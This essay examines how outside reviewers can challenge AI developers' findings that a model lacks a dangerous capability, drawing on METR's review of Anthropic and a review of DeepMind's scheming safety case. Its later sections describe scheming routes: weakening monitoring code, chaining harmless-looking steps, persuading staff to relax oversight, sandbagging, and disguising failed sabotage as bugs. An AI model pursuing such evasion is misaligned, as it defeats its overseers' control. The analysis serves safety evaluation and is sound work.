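The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, all large AI developers, use outside assessors. In a *confirmatory* assessment, the assessor examines whether the developer tested properly and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In a *robustness* assessment, the assessor chooses the methods and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Outsiders may also contribute expertise to the developer's own testing, but this doesn't count as a challenge to the finding.

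| Challenger | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Low, because the reviewers work for the company that gains from the result | Nearly everything | Knows the model and the test software, but may lack specialists in the field | Fastest, since nobody has to negotiate access |
| Outsider who checks the reasoning (confirmatory) | Higher, if the developer controls neither the fee nor the text | Test designs, scores, transcripts and answers from staff | Must understand both evaluation methods and the field | Weeks |
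| Outsider who runs different tests (robustness) | Higher still, because the methods are independent too | The model itself, preferably a version that does not refuse | Must be good at drawing out capabilities | Weeks, or longer if the tests are new |
| Adversarial advocate | Free of the developer's interest, but committed to a conclusion | As much as the authors of the safety case have | Must find flaws and build an argument from them | Slowest, because the two sides answer each other |

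Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing their design, or tracing the argument from the scores to the decision. Rerunning the tests is the weakest check against a false negative. It can expose a scoring error or an odd software setting, but an assessor who copies the developer's prompts and tools also copies their faults. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original buffer-overflow test, the result seemed to confirm that GPT-4 Turbo was bad at the task. They found otherwise only by using new tools of their own.

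In the earlier example of a test with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, 60 clean attempts cut the odds that the model was capable by a factor of 4.2. Another 60 clean attempts at the same test raise that factor only to about 5, whereas 60 at a different test, with its own unrelated 20% chance of a flaw, raise it to about 18. The gain is smaller if both tests share a weakness, such as poor scaffolding or the model recognising them as tests.

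Reviewing a test's design can catch flaws that a rerun would miss. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer may notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving, or that a test is so hard that it misses a risk already within reach. The reviewer won't see errors that appear only when the test runs. Tracing the argument won't reveal those errors either, but it is useful for negative results because it can catch one of the reasoning errors the forum lists, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

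Outside reviewers mostly need documents and answers to their questions for this kind of review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public version of the company's February 2026 report, and replies to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI gives outside teams a robustness role when it asks them to assess a capability by their own methods. For GPT-5, these assessments covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The drawback is that few people have both skill at drawing out capabilities and deep knowledge of a field such as virology. The forum's term "adversarial testing" mostly means trying to get past a model's safeguards. Such testing provides little evidence about an inability argument, which is supposed to hold with the safeguards removed.

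An internal team has the advantage of knowing where the problems are. For instance, Anthropic's staff concluded that one of their own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to bring out the model's ability. The forum accepts that insiders can run open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the people who did the original testing. But outside readers can't easily tell from the final report whether the insiders were independent enough.

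The forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that a model near one may also need robustness testing. This is sensible, though the forum's members are the companies under assessment, and it presents the report as a description of their practices, not a binding standard. The type of review should also depend on the suspected fault. Checking the reasoning will reveal, with little work, that a company has not explained why its scores imply safety, but if its elicitation looks weak, somebody has to run a better test.

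### The risk case

Clymer and colleagues propose the most developed version of an adversarial advocate. They want regulators to put AI systems "on trial", with outside experts presenting a risk case against the developer's safety case. The evaluator, who might be a regulator or an industry committee, then decides on the basis of both cases. The proposal draws on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee meetings, though Clymer and colleagues do not endorse every detail of them. At those meetings, outside experts discuss a product in person and vote formally. Members of the public and other organisations can often take part, and discussion that reveals no sensitive intellectual property goes on the public record.

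The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave simpler advice in her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that a safety analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who try to show that it is safe tend to find what they are looking for. A developer can follow this advice without a trial or a second team. In the virus example, the developer's reviewers would ask how a model that could coach a beginner might have scored 12 out of 100, rather than whether 12 is a low score.

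A reviewer assigned to argue against the finding has a reason to keep searching until time runs out, whereas a neutral reviewer can stop when the evidence looks good enough. Colleagues are also less likely to hold an objection against someone whose job was to raise it.

Readers learn nothing from the fact that an advocate bound to argue for danger objects, because the advocate would have objected anyway. They have to judge the content of the objections, which they may not be able to do. A neutral reviewer's overall verdict is informative even to readers who can't judge the arguments behind it. METR declined to endorse one of Anthropic's four main claims about sabotage by Opus 4.6 but agreed that the overall risk was very low, and readers could give weight to both statements. An advocate couldn't have made the second one. Advocates could partly remedy this by stating, alongside the case for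 risk, which of the objections they personally believe and how likely they think it is that the capability is present.

A trial also needs a judge. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they also ruled on the risk case, the company would be judging a case against itself. The proposal by Clymer and colleagues therefore makes most sense where a regulator or another outside body makes the final decision. Without one, a neutral reviewer who can publish a verdict is probably more useful than an advocate.

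### What experiments on devil's advocates found

Researchers have studied assigned opposition for decades, mostly in business decisions. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of students work on a business case using one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup made recommendations and the other criticised them until everyone could accept a revised version. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup had to produce a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. The consensus groups discussed the case until they agreed.

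Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept the group's decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison with managers in 1989, and both methods again led to better results than consensus.

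A risk case is closer to dialectical inquiry, because its writers build a rival argument as well as criticising the developer's. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's uncriticised recommendation, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. The uncriticised expert is a good comparison here because a decision-maker who reads only the developer's report is in much the same position as someone with a single expert's advice.

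Later experiments tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a role. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter did more than any of the three to stimulate original thinking and a range of solutions in the rest of the group. In a related study that year, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that an assigned advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held. If that happens in a safety review, a staged debate might make a developer more confident without making it better informed.

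Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested the same question on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, while in others there was real disagreement, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. This tendency is close to the bias that worries critics of safety cases, and the participants were people who make decisions at work. The study extends Nemeth's finding to a different measure but is not an exact replication.

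These results only partly apply to technical review. A business case usually has no correct answer, so researchers score the quality of the reasoning or count ideas. But a model either has a capability or lacks it, and a further test can often help settle which. If an advocate points out that the tools timed out on 30 tasks, the developer can run those tasks again, and the advocate's sincerity doesn't affect the result. Sincerity probably matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether diagnosing written laboratory problems is a good stand-in for coaching a beginner. Listeners can more easily dismiss such an objection if they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

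The groups in these experiments also met briefly, had equal access to the case and lost nothing if they were wrong. An AI company's staff, by contrast, may have spent months on a model and may own shares that gain value from its release, while an outside challenger knows far less about it than they do. Specialists' knowledge could make them better than students at answering a weak objection, but also better at explaining away a strong one. None of these studies measured how often an advocate finds a hidden dangerous capability or raises a false alarm, and both rates are needed to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

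The experiments favour choosing someone who already doubts the result. A decision-maker could ask several qualified people for their estimate before they read the developer's argument, then give the job to one whose estimate is high. The decision-maker should also ask the challenger to say in advance what result would change their mind, to avoid picking someone whom no evidence would satisfy. If every competent person available already accepts the finding, the decision-maker can fall back on assigning someone to argue against their own opinion.

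### Who has to be reviewed now

Anthropic's rules on outside review are unusually detailed, but a negative finding mostly escapes them. Its policy on catastrophic risks has provided since version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, for regular Risk Reports and for outside review of some of them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, makes a full review compulsory when two conditions hold:

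- Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that its readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

A finding that a model is below the AI research threshold therefore removes the obligation, and no finding about biological weapons creates it. The rule has some logic, because models over the threshold could do the most harm and outsiders can examine a report with few redactions. But it lets the company avoid compulsory review by reaching the conclusion that most needs checking. If the underlying tests were poor, readers can't make up for the missing review by studying the report, because they can't rerun the tests.

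The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close part of the gap. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint some of the company's directors. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company only had to consult the Trust about its choice of reviewers. Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The Trust can now have a whole report or a single section reviewed, in public or in private, whatever the report concludes.

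That power covers Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months. The Trust can apply it to a negative finding in a system card, such as the verdict that Claude Opus 5.5 is below the CB-2 threshold, only when a Risk Report covers the model. By then, the public may have been using the model for months. The policy also provides for an outside compliance review about once a year, but this examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

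Anthropic has often gone beyond these minimum requirements. METR reviewed the February 2026 report even though the company had found that Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of that threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good response to a doubtful negative finding, but it is voluntary and the company could stop doing it.

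The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. This duty applies whatever the developer's own tests find, so a negative result does not in itself exempt a model from review.

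A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, and the second is when the model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. A negative result can avoid outside evaluation under the second exception, because a developer may argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5 took this form, so it depended on the earlier verdict being right.

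In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much such a law helps in scrutinizing negative findings depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, a badly designed test would pass as long as the company ran it as planned. An auditor who also judges whether the evidence supports the company's claims would have reason to look at how hard the company tried to bring out the capability.

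The newest arrangements place evaluators inside the companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

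Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Their access doesn't depend on a model crossing a threshold, so they can investigate negative findings. However, six people can't examine all of them, and METR's expertise is in autonomous AI and AI research more than in biology. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators do narrower reviews.

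OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to extra expertise than to a challenge.

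Apollo's assignment comes closest to contesting a negative result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. They will assess four reassuring claims: training did not encourage such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it inside the company, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims mostly concern what models are inclined to do. The first phase as a whole covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a finding that a model can't help make a biological weapon falls outside it.

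The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's description supports this, since the company offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each evaluation. At the end of November 2026, both companies had begun to act on their pledges, but neither had committed to a review of any particular finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

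### Terms to agree before the review

The challenger and the developer should settle access first, because it limits which objections the challenger can test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. That may be enough to check an argument, but it is a poor basis for challenging a claim that a model lacks a capability. The challenger may need the full transcripts, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it and enough computing power to make many attempts. They also need to be able to make requests nobody expected, since the review is meant to find what the developer missed. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture from METR's embedded team, but these are unlikely to matter much in deciding whether a biology test was too weak.

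To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic bars reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. In its policy, Anthropic also warns against choosing a team whose income and standing depend entirely on repeat work from Anthropic and its peers.

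Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers depends on them for access, and might not be invited back after harsh findings. Having the Trust approve reviewers helps, and a regulator that paid for the work, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, would help more. Embedded staff may also grow close to the people they work beside. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* questions how independent they can be, and reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer colleagues can notice if the team's judgement slips. An advocate whose reputation depends on finding danger has the opposite conflict of interest, and should disclose that too.

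Publication rights determine whether anyone outside the company learns of an unresolved objection. At Anthropic, evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, but those in the middle tier don't. The company also has no veto over METR's embedded team. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, under which OpenAI may ask for information to be removed because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

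A stricter condition applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the test software had failed in half the runs, Apollo would need to find the failures in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The condition is a reasonable safeguard against misquotation if the evaluator can see the logs, but a serious restriction if they can't.

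The deadline has to give reviewers enough time to do the work. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, but METR took about seven weeks to review one section of one report. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that handover. A challenge at that stage has to reverse a decision that two senior people have already made. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

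Involving the challenger before testing starts would be better still. The challenger and developer could agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, leaving less to dispute once the results were in. The terms should also specify what happens if the review runs out of time. If an unfinished review counts as a pass, the developer gains by answering questions slowly. The alternative is to delay the release or label the result unreviewed.

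Finally, somebody at the company has to be responsible for answering. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers to set out their disagreements and recommendations, and the company expects to spend some time on their questions, but the clauses on outside review don't require it to respond to objections. The terms could name the person who made each claim and require that person to answer in writing every objection that specifies a flaw and a test to settle it. The person could run the test, withdraw or narrow the claim, or explain why the objection fails. If the challenger rejects the explanation, someone who neither wrote the claim nor gains from the release should decide whether it is good enough.

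## Carrying out the challenge, with two published reviews

A challenger who has access, a deadline and someone bound to reply can work through a negative result in a fixed order. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe most of the steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which came out of three months spent on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. In the virus example, a model solved 12 of 100 laboratory problems and its developer declared that it posed no significant biological risk. A challenge to that claim would go like this:

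1. Fix the claim and the decision that depends on it. "No significant biological risk" is too vague to test. The two sides might settle on "this version of the model, with web search, cannot coach a beginner through growing the virus, so it needs no stricter safeguards before the next tests in four months".
2. Work out independently how harm could occur. The developer thought of step-by-step coaching from written questions. A reviewer who has not yet studied the developer's account might think of beginners sending photographs of failed cultures.
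3. List the defeaters. Reviewers look for them premise by premise. Here, one might be that the software cut off 30 of the answers.
4. Weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the danger lies in photographs, a low score on written problems is almost as likely either way.
5. Build counter-cases from the most serious defeaters. One might run: beginners will send photographs, the test contained none, and the model reads images well, so the score does not show that the model is below the threshold.
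6. Get the developer's answer to each objection. It might repeat the test with photographs, narrow the claim to written help, or show that beginners' photographs are too poor to be useful.
7. Grade whatever survives by how much it should change the decision.

A counter-case is an argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It can succeed without showing that the model is dangerous, so it requires less proof than the risk case that Clymer and colleagues propose.

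Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their assessments alone before comparing them with one another's and the developer's, so that no one's list of dangers influences anyone else's. Their own team could only partly follow this advice because it had read DeepMind's paper before analysing how harm could occur.

Reviewers should talk to the developer before they finish the first five steps. The six members of Barrett's team first read the safety case separately and noted their doubts. Between them, they had already found many of the problems that they then spent six weeks developing in a structured review. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case at that stage and asked DeepMind for what was missing. Sending a rough list of defeaters in the first week or two might save both sides a lot of work.

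### Anthropic's claim about automated research

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that shows how the steps work when the developer cooperates. The review covered most of the steps, though METR didn't label them this way.

The claim was a chain of inferences. Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so the model presumably could not automate other dangerous research either, and the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low. The staff survey was the main support for the first step, on which the later steps depended.

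METR thought harm could also occur without full automation of research. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, progress might still speed up enough to cause the harms in Anthropic's own account. A correct finding that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research therefore doesn't rule out those harms.

Anthropic's staff already thought the model was speeding them up. *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes their estimates from the Opus 4.6 system card, which put productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half of the estimates were of a doubling or more. These figures are weak evidence, because METR, after running randomised trials with software developers, doubts that people judge such effects accurately. Someone who writes code twice as fast also doesn't necessarily make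 discoveries twice as fast. By August, when it had stronger models, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The possibility METR raised was real, but it was still unclear how large the effect had become.

METR graded each objection by its effect on the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn it, and a critical issue is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with it. The table shows the main objections in the updated review, with remedies METR suggested.

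| Objection | Grade | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on the survey covered every probability below 50% | Significant | Offer "very unlikely (<1%)", or let people enter any percentage |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Use other evidence as well as surveys |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant | Track measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research |
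| Anthropic did not argue for treating AI research as an early proxy | Significant | Compare AI with human experts in several fields |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Survey more people |

METR was right to call the small sample a minor weakness, because surveying 160 people would not have helped if the lowest available answer still meant anything from 0% to 50%. The wording could have made the results even less reliable. Anthropic put the danger level it hoped to exclude in the survey's title and placed the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

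METR's original review also listed a counting error as a significant issue. Anthropic had counted the employee who never directly answered the crucial question among those who thought the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed saying that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

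Anthropic may well have been right about what the employee meant. If so, the answer was missing data, like an attempt in which the tools crashed, but Anthropic had counted it as a negative. The numerical difference between 15 and 16 is small, but the most important respondents in a survey meant to detect a dangerous capability are the few who think they have seen it. Readers of the report would have concluded that there were none left.

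METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. It wrote the updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the count and make one smaller change. The survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after *modest* improvements to its scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic's report omitted "modest" when describing the scaffolding, so the staff's answers seemed to cover larger improvements too. METR dropped both objections from the updated version, but was still waiting for Anthropic to revise the public report when it published the reviews.

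METR recommends reading the original. The updated version gives Anthropic a clean rating for how it presented the evidence, and mentions only in a footnote or an appendix that a reviewer had found an error.

### How METR reached its verdict

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it rated as "Uncertain" the claim that the first finding is enough to establish that the risk is low. A reader who looked only at the two agreements could miss that METR had not accepted the reasoning that connects them.

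METR relied mainly on its own tests and on the lack of reports of automated research during months of public use. Anthropic also sent METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence.

The lack of reports is some evidence against full automation, but much weaker evidence against acceleration. If a model could replace researchers outright, someone would probably have noticed once it was on sale. But a company whose research had sped up by half might not announce it, and outsiders would find the speedup hard to measure.

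METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some of the issues as critical if it had not received enough. The same fault in the survey can therefore be graded significant or critical, depending on what else the reviewer knows. Someone who sees only the grade "significant" could easily think the developer's argument was nearly adequate. Reviewers could prevent this by giving two grades, one based on the developer's evidence alone and one based on everything they know.

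The review came too late to affect the release. It officially began on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the original claim nor the review covered. But much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from the model's public use during the delay. A reviewer with the same documents before release would not have had that evidence.

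Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto less useful in practice, since people would have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic allowed publication and redacted nothing. METR wants companies to have power only over redactions in future, and Anthropic has since given up any veto over the work of METR's embedded team.

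### DeepMind's claim that Gemini could not scheme

Barrett and colleagues had much less help from the developer, and the claim they examined was harder to test. It concerned *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), where they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming while in use inside the company.

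The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is operating.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks that awareness.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing AI with employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to tamper with something and hide the evidence. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it.

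If both abilities are necessary, this design's conclusion holds even if one of the two findings is wrong. For example, if the stealth and awareness findings each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. This benefit shrinks if a single flaw, such as deliberate underperformance, could invalidate both sets of tests.

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, naming many of the argument's weaknesses and releasing the tests. Few other developers give reviewers this much to examine. In August 2026, a team that included Barrett and Bloomfield reported in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that companies building on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, but that developers do not currently provide them.

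### From the claim to the list of defeaters

The reviewers had trouble even with the first step. In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the conclusion is that a misaligned model "could not cause severe harm", but the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, and the abstract adds "almost certainly". DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

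It was also unclear which decision the case supported. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard they thought right for a deployment decision. By that standard, they could fairly object that DeepMind had published no hazard log and set no numerical target for acceptable risk. Those objections are much weaker if DeepMind meant the paper as research.

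They also criticised the case for breaking the rules of Claims Argument Evidence, a method of laying out safety arguments whose guidance Bloomfield helped to write. Readers can reasonably give these complaints less weight than the ones about missing evidence.

For their independent view of how harm could occur, the reviewers first drew up a model of the whole system. It had eleven parts, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitoring software and the people who approve its work. They say DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. They then worked out four routes to harm:

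- A misaligned model that helps to write monitoring software weakens it slightly, and a later model exploits the gap.
- A misaligned model learns about its surroundings over many sessions, then links together steps that look harmless one at a time.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems.
- An engineer carelessly gives an AI agent too much access.

The first two apply directly to DeepMind's argument. A model needs less situational awareness than was assumed in the tests if stored notes supply facts it could not work out for itself, and it needs less stealth if no single step looks suspicious. The other two can happen without any scheming, so they count only against the broad claim in the diagram.

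Next, the reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. Several of those ten were serious: DeepMind's human comparison scores were few and noisy, its tests might not represent real sabotage, and a model might act too fast for people to oversee. The reviewers' main complaint about the ten was that DeepMind called them important but said the case would hold for the near future anyway, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

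Two of the new defeaters attack the argument's logic. One is that a model without situational awareness might still cause harm if its prompt contained the information it needed, and the other is that a model without stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either is right, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities, because lacking one is not enough to make a model safe.

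### Weighing the tests

Kaur's likelihood ratio gives the weight of a piece of evidence as a number, but Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades, from strong confirmation through moderate, weak and neutral to disconfirmation. They thought numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much to combine.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
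| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters | Weak | Weak |

The bottom row is weak because the same failures could have other causes. The language model might do better with the memory and tools it has in real use, or the tests might be too narrow.

Only two of the five stealth tests provided much evidence, those on covering tracks and evading a monitor. A model could fail the long strategy game of rule-breaking as easily from poor planning as from poor stealth. In a test of whether models could sabotage people's decisions, current models swayed those decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, but its results hardly support a claim that the models lack the capability.

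Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that the set amounted to about three distinct tests. By the formula for clean results, if a model fails all eleven tasks in a set of unrelated tasks, the upper confidence bound on the share of such tasks it can do is 24%. If the set has only three tasks and the model fails them all, the bound is 63%.

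The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it carefully, but that the grades were not directly useful. They recommend the process only if time permits. That recommendation seems too weak, because the table makes it easy to see the central problem, which is that DeepMind had reasonable evidence of what Gemini did on the tests but much weaker evidence of what it could do at work.

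### The three counter-cases

The first counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on tests. It has six parts, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. Some parts point to work DeepMind could do, such as testing awareness that builds up over several sessions or using elicitation methods that might expose sandbagging.

Another part would defeat almost any safety case built on testing. Barrett and colleagues say that a system able to cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. By the rule of three, doing so would take about three billion attempts without a failure. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which is a million times higher, although the two figures may not cover the same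 amount of use. The choice between them depends on how much risk to accept, which further tests of Gemini would not settle.

The second counter-case, about human oversight, is the most useful of the three. DeepMind assumed that people would watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch employees. But it didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. AI can produce more than people can read, and reviewers grow tired or come to trust it. DeepMind could answer this objection by measuring how well its reviewers catch harmful work under realistic conditions.

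This counter-case also exposes a problem that Barrett's team noticed on first reading. DeepMind presented an inability argument, but how much stealth a model needs depends on how good the company's controls are. If oversight became weaker, a model that had been unable to cause severe harm could become able to do so without changing. The claim therefore depends partly on DeepMind's controls, so a reviewer can't check it by studying Gemini alone.

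In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that no test of a product is enough by itself. They want evidence about how the company controls new versions, protects its testing software, makes safety decisions and trains its safety staff. Much of this would apply to any AI developer. The point about new versions is the most specific to DeepMind, which expected its finding to cover immediate successors for up to four months. During that time, developers try to improve a model's planning and its understanding of people, which makes it more useful but could also make it better at deception. DeepMind could deal with this by stating which changes in a model's behaviour or abilities would mean the finding no longer applies.

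### Whether accidents count against a claim about sabotage

DeepMind's first premise depends on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues chose two well-known accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

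The reviewers conclude that the deciding factors in both cases were access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks. Nobody needed to hide anything, so they infer that a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth.

Taken literally, DeepMind's claim covers accidents as well as intentional harm, so a large enough accident refutes it. The CrowdStrike outage is large enough by the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion minimum. Neither clearly fits DeepMind's description elsewhere of incidents that "significantly harm humanity".

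The accidents are weaker evidence about deliberate harm. They show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, and a saboteur could in principle submit the same change on purpose. But someone who makes an honest mistake doesn't have to hide a plan or explain earlier attempts. CrowdStrike's update was also a rare failure among many routine changes, so it doesn't show how easily a saboteur could find a similar gap.

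A saboteur's chance of success depends on whether a failed attempt raises suspicion. Suppose reviewers catch 99 out of 100 harmful changes. A saboteur who would come under suspicion after the first failure will almost certainly fail. If every failure looks like an ordinary bug, the saboteur can keep trying, and has a 63% chance of getting at least one change through in 100 attempts. AI coding agents make plenty of honest mistakes, so a misaligned one might easily pass off failed sabotage as another mistake. With this extra step, the accidents lend some support to the reviewers' view, but Barrett and colleagues don't make this argument, and it needs evidence about how people react to an AI's repeated errors.

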